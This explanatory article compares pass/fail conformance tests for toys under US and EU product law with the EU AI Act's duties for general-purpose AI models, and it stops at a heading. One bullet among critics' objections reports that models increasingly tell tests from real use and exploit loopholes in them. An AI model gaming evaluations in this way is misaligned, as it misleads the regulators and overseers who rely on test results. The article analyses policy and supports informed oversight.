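# Minimum Pass/Fail Safety Tests for General-Purpose AI Models

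## What is a minimum conformance test?

A conformance test is a fixed procedure that checks whether a product meets a stated requirement, with a result of either pass or fail. Regulators require some everyday goods to pass such tests before they can be sold. The test sets a minimum when every product of its kind must pass and manufacturers are free to exceed the requirement. Some people now want the same kind of test for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products.

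A conformance test needs a written requirement to test against. *Conformance Testing 101*, an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for people who test voting machines, explains that a test can check only what the specification covers. A product that fails certainly does not conform, but one that passes every test may still violate the specification in some way that nobody tested.

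### Five parts, and a toy

A conformance test has five parts: a requirement, a procedure, a sample of items to test, a pass mark, and a consequence for failing. The American rule on small parts in toys has all five.

*Small Parts*, a guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, explains a requirement meant to prevent choking. It defines a small part as any object that fits completely inside a particular cylinder, which is roughly the size of the fully expanded throat of a child under three. A toy for that age group may not be a small part, include one as a separate piece, or shed one under rough handling. The cylinder turns the general aim of preventing choking into a specific test that a laboratory can run in a minute.

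The procedure takes only a few lines in eCFR's *Size requirements and test procedure*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. The tester puts the toy in the cylinder without squeezing it. If it fits entirely, in any orientation, it fails. If it doesn't fit, the tester tries to break it. For toys meant for babies up to 18 months, eCFR's *Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys and other articles* gives the details:

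- Drop the toy ten times from 4.5 feet onto vinyl tile over concrete (large toys, and those of three pounds or more, are exceptions).
- Twist any part a child could grip, in both directions, with a torque of up to 2 inch-pounds.
- Pull on it with a force of 10 pounds for ten seconds, then pull again at a right angle.
- Press a metal disc with 20 pounds of force against any surface that a child can reach and the floor did not hit.

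Whatever comes off goes into the cylinder too, apart from scraps of paper, fabric, string and the like.

The federal rule reprinted in CustomsMobile's *General requirements* sets no fixed sample size for testing toys. The manufacturer must submit enough of them to give "a high degree of assurance" about the whole product. It can submit fewer if its output hardly varies, and may have to submit more if its output is uneven. If even one toy fails, the manufacturer cannot certify the product until it has found the cause and dealt with it.

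Nobody may import, sell or otherwise distribute a toy that breaks the rule, and toys already in people's homes can be recalled. The regulator does not have to wait for a child to choke. In August 2026 a Chinese seller recalled about 21,758 sets of wooden stacking beads, although no one had reported an injury, according to CPSC's *TooyBing Wooden Bead Stacking Toys Recalled* and FOX 29's *More than 21,000 children's toys sold on Amazon recalled over choking hazard* (2026). Two months earlier a doll set was also recalled, partly because the eyes of its plush bear could come off, according to CPSC's *BABESIDE Doll and Stroller Childrens Toys Recalled* (2026).

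The test covers only one hazard. A toy can pass it and still have too much lead in its paint, which a separate rule limits.

### The same parts for a chatbot

Now take an invented test for a chatbot.

1. Requirement: the chatbot refuses requests for plainly dangerous help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent.
2. Procedure: a tester sends each request in a fresh conversation, using the version and settings that ordinary customers will get, and a grader marks each answer as a refusal or not.
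3. Sample: 300 requests, hidden from the developer beforehand.
4. Pass mark: 95% refused, which means at least 285 of the 300.
5. Consequence: below 285, the developer may not release the model until it has fixed the problem and passed again on new requests.

The chatbot test is much like the toy test, but it differs in what the tester samples and how repeatable the results are. The toy laboratory samples toys because one unit may be weaker than the next. Copies of a model are identical, so the chatbot's tester samples from the unlimited number of requests that users might type. The same model can also produce different outputs from the same input, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. They want standards to define reproducibility as stable measurements within known limits, rather than identical outputs.

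The 300 requests in the chatbot test should be kept secret, because a developer who saw them could train the model to refuse those requests and little else. The size of the cylinder in the toy test is public, which does no harm because designing a toy too big to fit in it achieves the rule's purpose.

The toy test's pass mark is based on the anatomy of small children, whereas the chatbot test's 95% reflects a judgement that fifteen dangerous answers in 300 are tolerable. Another regulator might allow none. A chatbot that refused every request, even one for a soup recipe, would score 100%, so a usable version of the test would also need to include some harmless requests.

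### Behaviour and dangerous capability

The 300-request test is a behaviour test. It measures what the model does when asked for something, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures what the model is able to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) roughly defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency to behave in a certain way. For example, a model may be able to teach someone to make a bioweapon but still refuse to do so.

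Their main criticism is of questionnaires, a weaker kind of behaviour test in which researchers describe a situation and record what the model says it would do. The 300 requests avoid part of that problem because, for a plain chatbot, refusing is itself the behaviour being tested. The same model may not refuse such requests when a company builds it into an agent, a system that can use tools and act on its own.

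In a dangerous-capability test, testers try to get the model to show a dangerous skill. For example, they might give it a simulated company network and see how far it gets in breaking in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the areas that need such tests, including cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, AI research itself, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. This is plausible because a tester who fails to get a dangerous result may just not have found the right way to ask.

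A high score is good on a refusal test, but on a capability test it triggers safeguards or blocks the release, so a developer in a hurry would prefer a low one. A model too weak to do harm passes a capability test without any safety work, while a very capable model may still be released with safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released new models with added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

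Companies already write such rules for themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes their safety frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which certain safeguards follow if a model's capabilities cross a threshold. But each company picks its own threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm would result. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

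Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard that any company may exceed, and for misuse they try to derive it from expected harm. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher if the developer publishes the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and alter it, because users can then remove the safety training. This method produces figures for cyberattacks, though most of the inputs are the team's own illustrative estimates. For biological weapons, one of the most serious dangers on the list, they found the evidence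 too thin to support any number, so they could not yet say where the pass mark should be.

### Things that resemble a conformance test

Some other ways of checking on AI companies lack one or more of the five parts.

A graded rating has no pass mark. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety frameworks in percentages, and gave one framework 25% for outside validation of its risk models. That score is poor, but the rating doesn't set a minimum below which the company has to stop.

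A transparency duty requires a developer to publish information, often in a model card, which accompanies a release and describes the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A developer whose model refused only 100 of the 300 requests would still comply as long as the card reported that result.

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can address hazards that no standard test covers. But the developer chooses the claims and evidence without a fixed procedure, and an assessor has to judge whether the argument holds. A result from the refusal test could be part of that evidence. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for neglecting this and concentrating on justifying the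 system at the point of deployment.

A management-system certificate is probably the easiest to mistake for a product test, because it comes from an outside auditor and has an official-looking number. The main standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation sets up, runs and improves its management of AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) stresses that it is not a technical specification for individual systems. A company could hold the certificate while one of its models refused 290 of 300 test requests and another refused 150.

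An experiment by the same team suggests why the difference matters. They assessed a system, originally part of an art installation, that reads emotions from faces, using a detailed catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Technical tests exposed reliability problems that a review of documents alone could have missed. Good management still has value, and under the toy rule a factory with a consistent process may submit fewer samples, though it still has to submit some.

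### Who does the checking

Several different parties could run the 300 requests. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, classifies them by their relation to the product. The first party is the supplier, including any consultant it hires and controls. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as a big customer does. The vocabulary gives regulators who protect consumers as another example, because they stand in for users, though a government, unlike a customer, can order a product off the market. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product.

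In the vocabulary, a declaration is a supplier's statement that its own product conforms, and a certification is the same kind of statement made by a third party. Accreditation applies to laboratories and certification bodies, not to products. It formally confirms that such a body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

Toy certification combines testing by an outside laboratory with a declaration by the company. CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance* says that more than 600 laboratories worldwide are accepted to do the testing. CPSC's *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory* explains that they are private organisations accredited to international standards. CPSC accepts laboratories separately for each rule, so one that may test for small parts may not be able to test for lead. The manufacturer or importer then issues the "Children's Product Certificate" itself,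 which makes it a declaration in ISO/IEC's terms. According to CPSC's *Initial Testing*, companies must train staff not to pressure laboratories for better results, and they may not describe a toy as "CPSC-approved". They must also test again after any material change to the product, and most must test at least once a year even if nothing has changed.

Much of this is missing for AI models. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on their own private tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The paper distinguishes three levels of access, from "black-box", with minimal information about the model, to "white-box", with full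 access to the model and comprehensive information. The refusal test would need only black-box access, since the tester just sends requests and reads the answers, and this is a large part of its appeal as a minimum test. Retesting would be harder than for toys, because developers update models frequently and a regulator would have to decide which updates count as a material change.

### The question

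Should regulators require every general-purpose AI model to pass a set of simple tests of this kind before anyone deploys it? Critics raise three objections:

- Companies may treat the tests as a box to tick, and collect passes without making their models any safer.
- Developers may tune models to the test, and the models themselves may game it, since they have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in it, as Bengio and colleagues report.
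- The legal floor may become a ceiling, the most that any company bothers to do or that any lower government may demand.

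## How does European product law turn safety requirements into tests?

Under European product law, legislators usually state the safety result they want and leave a standards body outside government to work out the test. Authorities then presume that a product made to the resulting standard meets the law. The American small-parts rule, by contrast, specifies the cylinder and the drop height in the regulation itself. The European Union (EU) built its system over about three decades, mostly by fixing problems in the previous version.

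### From detailed directives to broad ones

The first European product laws contained all the technical detail themselves. According to the European Commission's official handbook, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), this "Old Approach" usually reflected authorities' lack of confidence that companies would be rigorous about health and safety. Until 1986 these laws needed unanimous agreement, so a single government could delay one over a technical detail.

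The European Court of Justice helped to change that in *Cassis de Dijon* (1979). Quimbee's *Rewe-Zentral Aktiengesellschaft v. Bundesmonopolverwaltung fur Branntwein (Cassis de Dijon Case)* recounts that an importer could not sell Cassis de Dijon, a French liqueur, in Germany because it had less than the 25% alcohol that German law required in any liqueur. The court ruled against Germany. As the European Commission explains the case law, a product lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle be free to move to all the others. A state may block it only to protect a legitimate public interest, and only if the measure is proportionate.

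A weak liqueur was an easy case, but governments could often argue that their own safety rules for products such as pressure vessels or toys were necessary. Europe therefore still needed common rules for dangerous products, though the ruling suggested that they could be much shorter. If a state could reject a product only for failing an essential requirement, European law needed to cover only those requirements.

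It took six years for legislators to act on this. In March 1985 a British minister was still describing technical harmonisation as "disappointingly slow", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 27 March 1985 vol 76 cc220-1W* (1985), the official record of the British Parliament. That May the Council (1985), in which ministers of the member states meet, adopted the "New Approach". It has four principles:

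- Directives contain only essential requirements, meaning safety results that a product must achieve, without saying how.
- Standards bodies write the technical specifications.
- The specifications remain voluntary.
- National authorities must presume that products made to those standards meet the essential requirements.

Under the New Approach, one directive could cover a whole industry. The European Commission counts some 27 directives based on it, against about 700 traditional ones for industrial products. The Commission also notes that the method suits only subjects where legislators can separate the essential requirements from the technical detail, the products are similar enough to share requirements, and standards can address the hazards.

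An inspector in Denmark still had little reason to trust a certificate from an unfamiliar laboratory in Portugal. In 1989 and 1990 the Council responded with the "Global Approach", a common set of assessment procedures called modules. Governments also began to notify one another of the organisations they had designated to assess products, which is why these are called notified bodies. European standards set out how competent these bodies had to be.

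By the late 1990s the European Commission was concerned about how well the system worked in practice. A long review found weaknesses in the supervision of notified bodies, the meaning of the CE mark, and market surveillance (checks on goods already on sale). The New Legislative Framework of 2008 addressed these weaknesses. It gave accreditation a legal basis, set clear duties for importers, and provided a template for later product laws. The Commission considers market surveillance the most important addition, because the older rules had concentrated on the point when a product first reached the market. A 2019 regulation strengthened market surveillance, especially for online sales.

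### One teddy bear, from law to shop

A 2009 directive currently governs toys such as a toddler's teddy bear with fibre stuffing and plastic eyes. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), entered into force in January 2026 but mostly applies from August 2030, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The process for bringing the bear to market is much the same under both.

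European product law starts with an essential requirement. For example, toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, must be "of such dimensions as to prevent them being swallowed or inhaled". The law doesn't specify a measurement or a force. A more general requirement covers unlisted hazards. A toy must not endanger anyone when used as intended or in a foreseeable way, given how children behave.

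The Commission then asks one of the three European standards bodies to write a standard, specifying the legal requirements to cover and a deadline. CEN, whose members are the national standards bodies of the 27 EU states and seven other countries, writes the standard for the bear's mechanical safety. That standard is EN 71, and its first part covers mechanical and physical hazards.

According to *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), experts next write a draft in a working group. The national standards bodies then vote and comment on it in a stage called the enquiry. They often ask for opposite changes, and the experts look for a compromise or reject some comments. A formal vote follows, and a "no" can send the text back for another round. An annex matches the clauses of the standard to the legal requirements they support. Bisconti and Galisai consider this crucial because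 a vague match weakens the presumption of conformity and invites litigation.

The finished standard contains the numbers that the law leaves out. According to SGS's *International Safety Standards Reference Guide for Toys and Premiums*, a handbook from a testing company, the tester pulls a part of up to 6 mm with 50 newtons and a larger part with 90. Ninety newtons is about the force of nine kilograms hanging from the bear's eye, and twice the force in the American test for babies' toys. If the eye comes off and fits inside the small-parts cylinder, the bear fails.

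At this point the standard has no special legal force. It becomes a harmonised standard, which carries a presumption of conformity, only after the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. For example, CEN approved a new edition of EN 71's first part in December 2025 and published it in January 2026, according to BSI's *Safety of toys* (2026). But on 25 February 2026 the Official Journal still cited the 2018 edition, according to SGS's *EU Toy Standards Status* (2026). A manufacturer that followed only the new edition would not have had the presumption of conformity on that date.

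The presumption is also limited to what the standard covers. Pouget and colleagues point out that a working group may settle a dispute by leaving out the contested material. The resulting standard may then cover less than the Commission asked for.

Before selling the bear, the manufacturer must analyse its hazards, including chemicals, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity. If cited standards cover all the relevant requirements and the manufacturer has applied them in full, it may carry out the whole assessment itself. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Toy Safety*, from a session with Chinese manufacturers, confirms that in-house testing is enough and that the company decides how many toys to test. If the standards do not exist, or the manufacturer has applied only some of them, it must send the toy to a notified body.

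The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the bear, and keeps the technical file for ten years. From 2030, a "digital product passport" will replace the declaration. Anyone will be able to reach it through a code on the toy, and customs systems will automatically check that an imported toy has a passport.

Once the bear is on sale, no member state may block it over hazards the law covers, as long as it complies. Authorities make spot checks. They can demand the technical file, normally within 30 days, and if the manufacturer doesn't produce it, they can make the company pay for a test by a notified body. They can also act against a toy that meets every specific requirement but is still dangerous. The European Parliament and Council kept this power because some toys that met the specific requirements had still put children at risk.

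A government may remove a product because the standard was inadequate, even though the manufacturer followed it. The Council planned for this in 1985. A government that withdraws a product certified or declared compliant must tell the Commission whether the manufacturer ignored the requirements, misapplied the standard, or followed an inadequate standard. In the last case, the Commission can withdraw its citation of the standard and ask for a better one.

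### Modules A to H

The bear's manufacturer assessed its own product, which is the least demanding procedure available. EU law has eight basic assessment modules, and each product law specifies which ones a manufacturer may use.

| Module | What happens | Role of the notified body |
|---|---|---|
| A: internal production control | The manufacturer documents the design, controls production and declares conformity | None in the basic version |
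| B: type examination | An outside body examines the design, usually with a specimen, and issues a certificate | Examines the design only, so another module must cover production |
| C: conformity to type | The manufacturer makes sure that production matches the certified type | None in the basic version |
| D: production quality assurance | The manufacturer runs a quality system for production and final testing | Approves and audits the system |
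| E: product quality assurance | The manufacturer runs a quality system for final inspection and testing | Approves and audits the system |
| F: product verification | An outside body checks finished products against the certified type | Tests every item or a statistical sample |
| G: unit verification | An outside body examines a single product, often a one-off | Tests that item |
| H: full quality assurance | The manufacturer runs a quality system for design, production and testing | Approves and audits the system |

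Modules C to F normally follow module B. Several modules have variants. For example, A1 adds product tests to the manufacturer's own checks, and H1 adds an outside examination of the design to the quality system.

Legislators choose the procedure mainly by risk. The European Commission describes a range from internal control, for simple products or those without serious risks, to full quality assurance with a design examination, for severe risks or complex technology. Under the EU's 2016 law on personal protective equipment, for example, the maker of gardening gloves uses module A (internal control). For a bicycle helmet, a notified body examines the type, and the manufacturer then controls production itself. For a respirator or a harness that stops a fall, where a defect could kill, the notified body also keeps checking production, by testing samples or auditing the quality system.

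How a product is made also affects how it is assessed. Testing each item makes sense for a single large machine but rarely for a million identical plugs, so the law often relies on a factory audit for mass-produced goods. Module H, which uses such an audit, is more like a management-system certificate than a toy test, though it ties the quality system to the legal requirements for a specific kind of product.

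For toys, the choice depends more on whether good standards exist than on how dangerous the individual toy is. Toys go through modules B and C if they don't fully follow such standards or if the manufacturer thinks their design or purpose calls for an outside check.

### What the CE mark means

Under European law, the CE mark on a toy is the manufacturer's own statement, not a laboratory's approval. The European Parliament and Council define it as a marking by which the manufacturer indicates that the toy conforms to the applicable requirements. A toy can carry the mark even if nobody outside the company has examined it.

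The CE mark alone doesn't show whether an outside body examined the product. A notified body's identification number appears next to the letters only if that body helps check production. Toys that need a notified body need it only for the type examination, so a toy that passed one carries the same mark, without a number, as a toy that its manufacturer tested itself.

The American system is stricter on this point, since it requires an accepted outside laboratory to test children's toys. The EU relies more on market surveillance and liability after products go on sale. Since 1985, European law has made producers liable for damage from defective products even when they were not at fault. The European Commission says this liability made it easier for public authorities to accept manufacturers' declarations.

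A Commission evaluation, summarised by the European Parliament and Council in the new regulation, found that the 2009 toy directive, which allowed self-declaration, was generally effective in protecting children but that many non-compliant and unsafe toys were still on the market. That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that compulsory outside testing would have kept those toys out, because a seller willing to put a false CE mark on a toy can just as easily skip a required laboratory test. The wooden beads recalled in 2026 reached American homes despite a US requirement for outside testing.

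### Voluntary, up to a point

A toy company does not have to follow EN 71. If it invents a new way of fixing eyes to toy bears and thinks the standard pull test is wrong for that design, it may use its own test. It must then prove that the bear meets the essential requirement, which for a toy means paying a notified body for a type examination. The certificate needs a review at least every five years, and sooner if the materials or the manufacturing process change. A competitor that follows the standard needs neither the examination nor the reviews.

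Bisconti and Galisai describe the presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of evidence. A company that uses a cited standard can point to a method that others have already judged adequate, while one that departs from it has to defend its approach in detail. The notified body faces a similar difficulty because it needs something to judge an unusual product against, and the standard is the obvious choice. Companies are still free to depart from the standard, but that freedom is most useful to those with an unusual product and the money to prove it safe.

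The arrangement also depends on the standards arriving on time. Pouget and colleagues note that the standards bodies have often been late, for instance with medical devices and radio equipment. Without a standard, a manufacturer faces the more expensive route. The new toy regulation therefore lets the Commission write "common specifications" with the same legal effect as standards, but only in exceptional cases, such as when the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate.

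Even a detailed standard can lead to disputes if it leaves out a test condition. At the European Commission's session in China, one manufacturer complained about a rule meant to stop children trapping their fingers near a toy's wheels. The rule says that if a 5 mm rod fits into a gap, a 12 mm rod must fit as well. The company's gap was 4.6 mm, but a European authority had pushed the 5 mm rod in hard and failed the toy. The standard did not specify how much force to use. The answer was that the rod should go in without any force, so the authority had apparently run the test wrongly.

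### Who writes the standards

If standards are so hard to avoid, it matters who writes them. CEN does not pay the experts who draft them. According to Pouget and colleagues, who studied the process in connection with AI standards, the experts come through national standards bodies, which typically charge a fee to take part. Employers or other interested groups often cover an expert's salary and travel. A code of conduct requires the experts to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, and they may not disclose drafts or discussions. Consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses have their own European organisations, some of them EU-funded, that can comment without joining a national committee.

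Critics object that this leaves public questions to private committees. Parliament votes on the sentence about parts that children might swallow, but a committee sets the figure of 90 newtons. The committee meetings are closed to the public, and large companies can afford to send more people than consumer groups can. Citizens usually have to buy the standard to read the figure in the original.

The Court of Justice has dealt with parts of this complaint in two cases. In the first, James Elliott (2016), a builder sued its supplier of crushed rock after the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre cracked. The builder blamed pyrite in the rock, which can make it swell. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the European standard for such rock. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because harmonised standards form part of EU law. A private body had written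 the standard, but the Commission had requested and supervised the work, and the standard's legal effects came from its citation in the Official Journal.

In the same judgment, the Court held that the presumption of conformity, which helps a product onto the market, did not bind an Irish judge who had to decide whether the rock was of adequate quality under ordinary sales law. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer.

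*Blue Guide updated*, from KAN, a German organisation for workplace safety and standards, calls the judgment controversial. This is understandable, because if a standard is part of the law, the Commission has to answer for text it did not write. That gives the Commission a reason to check drafts more closely, which would slow the process and make the committees somewhat less independent.

In the second case, Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three of them parts of EN 71. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because citizens must be able to find out what the law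 requires of them and of others.

The judgment did not abolish copyright in standards or require CEN to publish them all online for free. In 2025, Pouget and colleagues thought its effect on sales of standards was still unclear, and the BSI edition of the new 2026 toy standard is sold as usual. The two rulings brought the standards under the courts' jurisdiction and gave the public access to them, but did not change who sits on the committees.

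The main defence of the committees is their expertise. Few legislators could say how hard a toddler pulls at a teddy bear's eye, and a law full of such figures would soon go out of date, as the Old Approach had shown. Experts in a mature field can often turn long experience into a number, such as the permissible amount of lead in a food, although Pouget and colleagues doubt that the experts now writing standards for AI can do the same. Expertise is a good reason to let committees settle questions of measurement, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much safety is worth paying for.

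The 2011 edition of EN 71 introduced a test for the seams of soft toys with fibrous stuffing. After a pull of 70 newtons on the seam, a 12 mm wide probe, representing two of a child's fingers, must not go in deeper than 6 mm. Chinese manufacturers told the European Commission that cheap, hand-finished toys could not pass. The Commission replied that only compliant toys may be sold in the EU, whatever the cost. Yet according to the standard's explanatory notes, nobody was sure how dangerous the stuffing was.

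Experts did not make that choice alone. Some member states believed their accident data showed that children could choke on clumps of filling, so they used their power to challenge the standard, and CEN had to change it. Governments can therefore overrule a committee when they have the evidence and the will. Parents and small manufacturers lack this power and have to persuade a government or a standards body to act for them.

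## What does the EU AI Act require of general-purpose models?

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Only part of it works like the EU's law on toys. It requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them for serious dangers, but it sets no score that a model must reach. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and the authorities can challenge that decision.

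### Two tracks

The Act regulates high-risk AI systems in the same way that EU law regulates toys. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that a system is high-risk if its use is on a list in the Act, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, or if it belongs to a product, such as an MRI scanner, that already needs an outside assessment under another EU law. The essential requirements for these systems include risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an "appropriate level of accuracy". Harmonised standards should supply the detail. Most providers may assess their own systems, but some need a notified body to do it. Compliant systems carry the CE mark.

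Articles 53 and 55 set out the duties of a general-purpose model's developer, and they have applied since August 2025. None of the above applies to the model as such, so its developer does not have to use a notified body, sign a declaration of conformity or put a CE mark on it.

Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a company builds a general-purpose model into a tool that marks school exams, the tool is a high-risk system and has to meet the product-style requirements. The model inside it remains subject only to the rules for models.

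### What developers must do

The duties depend on how much computing power went into training. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Above 10^25, the law treats it as posing "systemic risk". The Commission can also put a model in this class on other grounds. In 2025 the class included GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the leading models of late 2026 are almost certainly in it.

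*Article 53* of the EU AI Act lists the duties of every provider of general-purpose models. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, including the test results, and show this documentation to the authorities on request. They must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 53 requires providers to record poor test results but not to improve them.

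Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- Evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
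- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

They must also notify the Commission that they have such a model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

The duty to evaluate comes closest to a conformance test, but it lacks most of the five parts of the small-parts rule. It requires a procedure without naming one, and it gives no sample size or pass mark. Article 55 also requires mitigation without specifying how low the remaining risk must be.

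### Standards, codes and other means

The Act offers several ways to fill these gaps. Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, applies the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission must request standards "without undue delay" for all the high-risk requirements but "as applicable" for models, which gives it more freedom to delay. Article 41 adds common specifications as a fallback, as the new toy regulation does.

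Until a standard for models exists, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Article 56, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for encouraging such codes. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying.

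Following a code of practice gives a developer less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. CSET described the current Code of Practice as carrying a presumption of conformity, but the European Commission says that only harmonised standards carry one. A developer that follows the Code has a recognised way to argue that it complies with the Act, but the authorities need not presume that it does.

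### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Commission released the voluntary Code in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's transparency and copyright chapters address the obligations in Article 53, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers covered by Article 55. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support that month, and Meta said it would not sign.

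CSET describes the safety chapter as a process a developer follows before each major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model or a significant update. Here is how a hypothetical developer might apply it to cyberattacks.

1. **Define risk tiers.** The developer writes a safety framework with measurable tiers based on what a model can do. In tier 1 the model cannot break into a simulated company network. In tier 2 it can do so with an expert's help, and in tier 3 it can do so alone.
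2. **Set acceptance criteria.** The developer decides that it will release a tier 2 model only if it monitors users for misuse, and that it will not release a tier 3 model at all.
3. **Identify the risks.** Developers must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and write scenarios of how each could cause harm. One scenario might be a criminal gang using the model against a hospital.
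4. **Evaluate.** The developer runs state-of-the-art tests. These may include uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. It combines the results with other evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
5. **Decide.** If every risk is at an acceptable level, the release can go ahead. Otherwise the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
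6. **Justify and monitor.** The developer writes a report explaining why it judged the risks acceptable, and it keeps watching for problems after release.

Suppose a rival uses the same tiers but accepts tier 3 models if it monitors their users. The rival could then release a tier 3 model that the first developer could not, though both had followed the same steps. Anterola and colleagues found that real companies' thresholds already differ in this way.

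The process still constrains developers because they must write down their criteria before seeing the results. CSET points out that this stops a company from relaxing its limits while deciding whether to release a model. This requirement was progress in 2025, when assessments of the leading companies found that almost none had defined an acceptable level of risk.

However, outsiders have little chance to compare these limits. A developer has to publish summaries of its framework and model report only if the model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

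### No official pass mark

The EU has no official pass mark for general-purpose models. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum refusal rate, a maximum success rate on a hacking test or a tolerable probability of disaster. Developers do not need official approval to release a model. The threshold of 10^25 operations only determines which duties apply, so exceeding it does not mean a model has failed a safety test.

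A recent ban comes closer to a minimum requirement for behaviour. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, outlaws AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it applies to systems intended for this purpose, and to other systems if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

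An authority could investigate a suspect system with a test like the 300-request one, sending it many requests for such images and counting the failures. But there is no official figure to compare the count with. Under the regulation's explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The ban applies to finished AI systems, such as image apps, not to the models inside them.

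### What the AI Office can do if it disagrees

If the AI Office thinks the rival was wrong to release its tier 3 model, it can demand information, and if that is not enough to judge compliance, it can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows such testing to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's servers or by other means. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. The power to test models applies only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, a year after the duties themselves.

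According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request safeguards if its evaluation of a model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. A recital reprinted in *Article 94*, on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, treats these requests as a means of enforcing the obligations.

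Article 93 also gives the Commission a general power to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter is about representatives of foreign providers). Oddly, this power doesn't mention Article 55, which covers the most dangerous models. To get better safeguards on such a model, the Commission therefore seems to need to do its own evaluation first, unless the developer volunteers them.

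These powers resemble those used in market surveillance of toys, but toy inspectors can rely on a numerical limit. Without one, the AI Office would have to persuade the developer, and perhaps a court, that its concern was serious and that the developer's own threshold was too lax.

### The standards are late, and cover the other track

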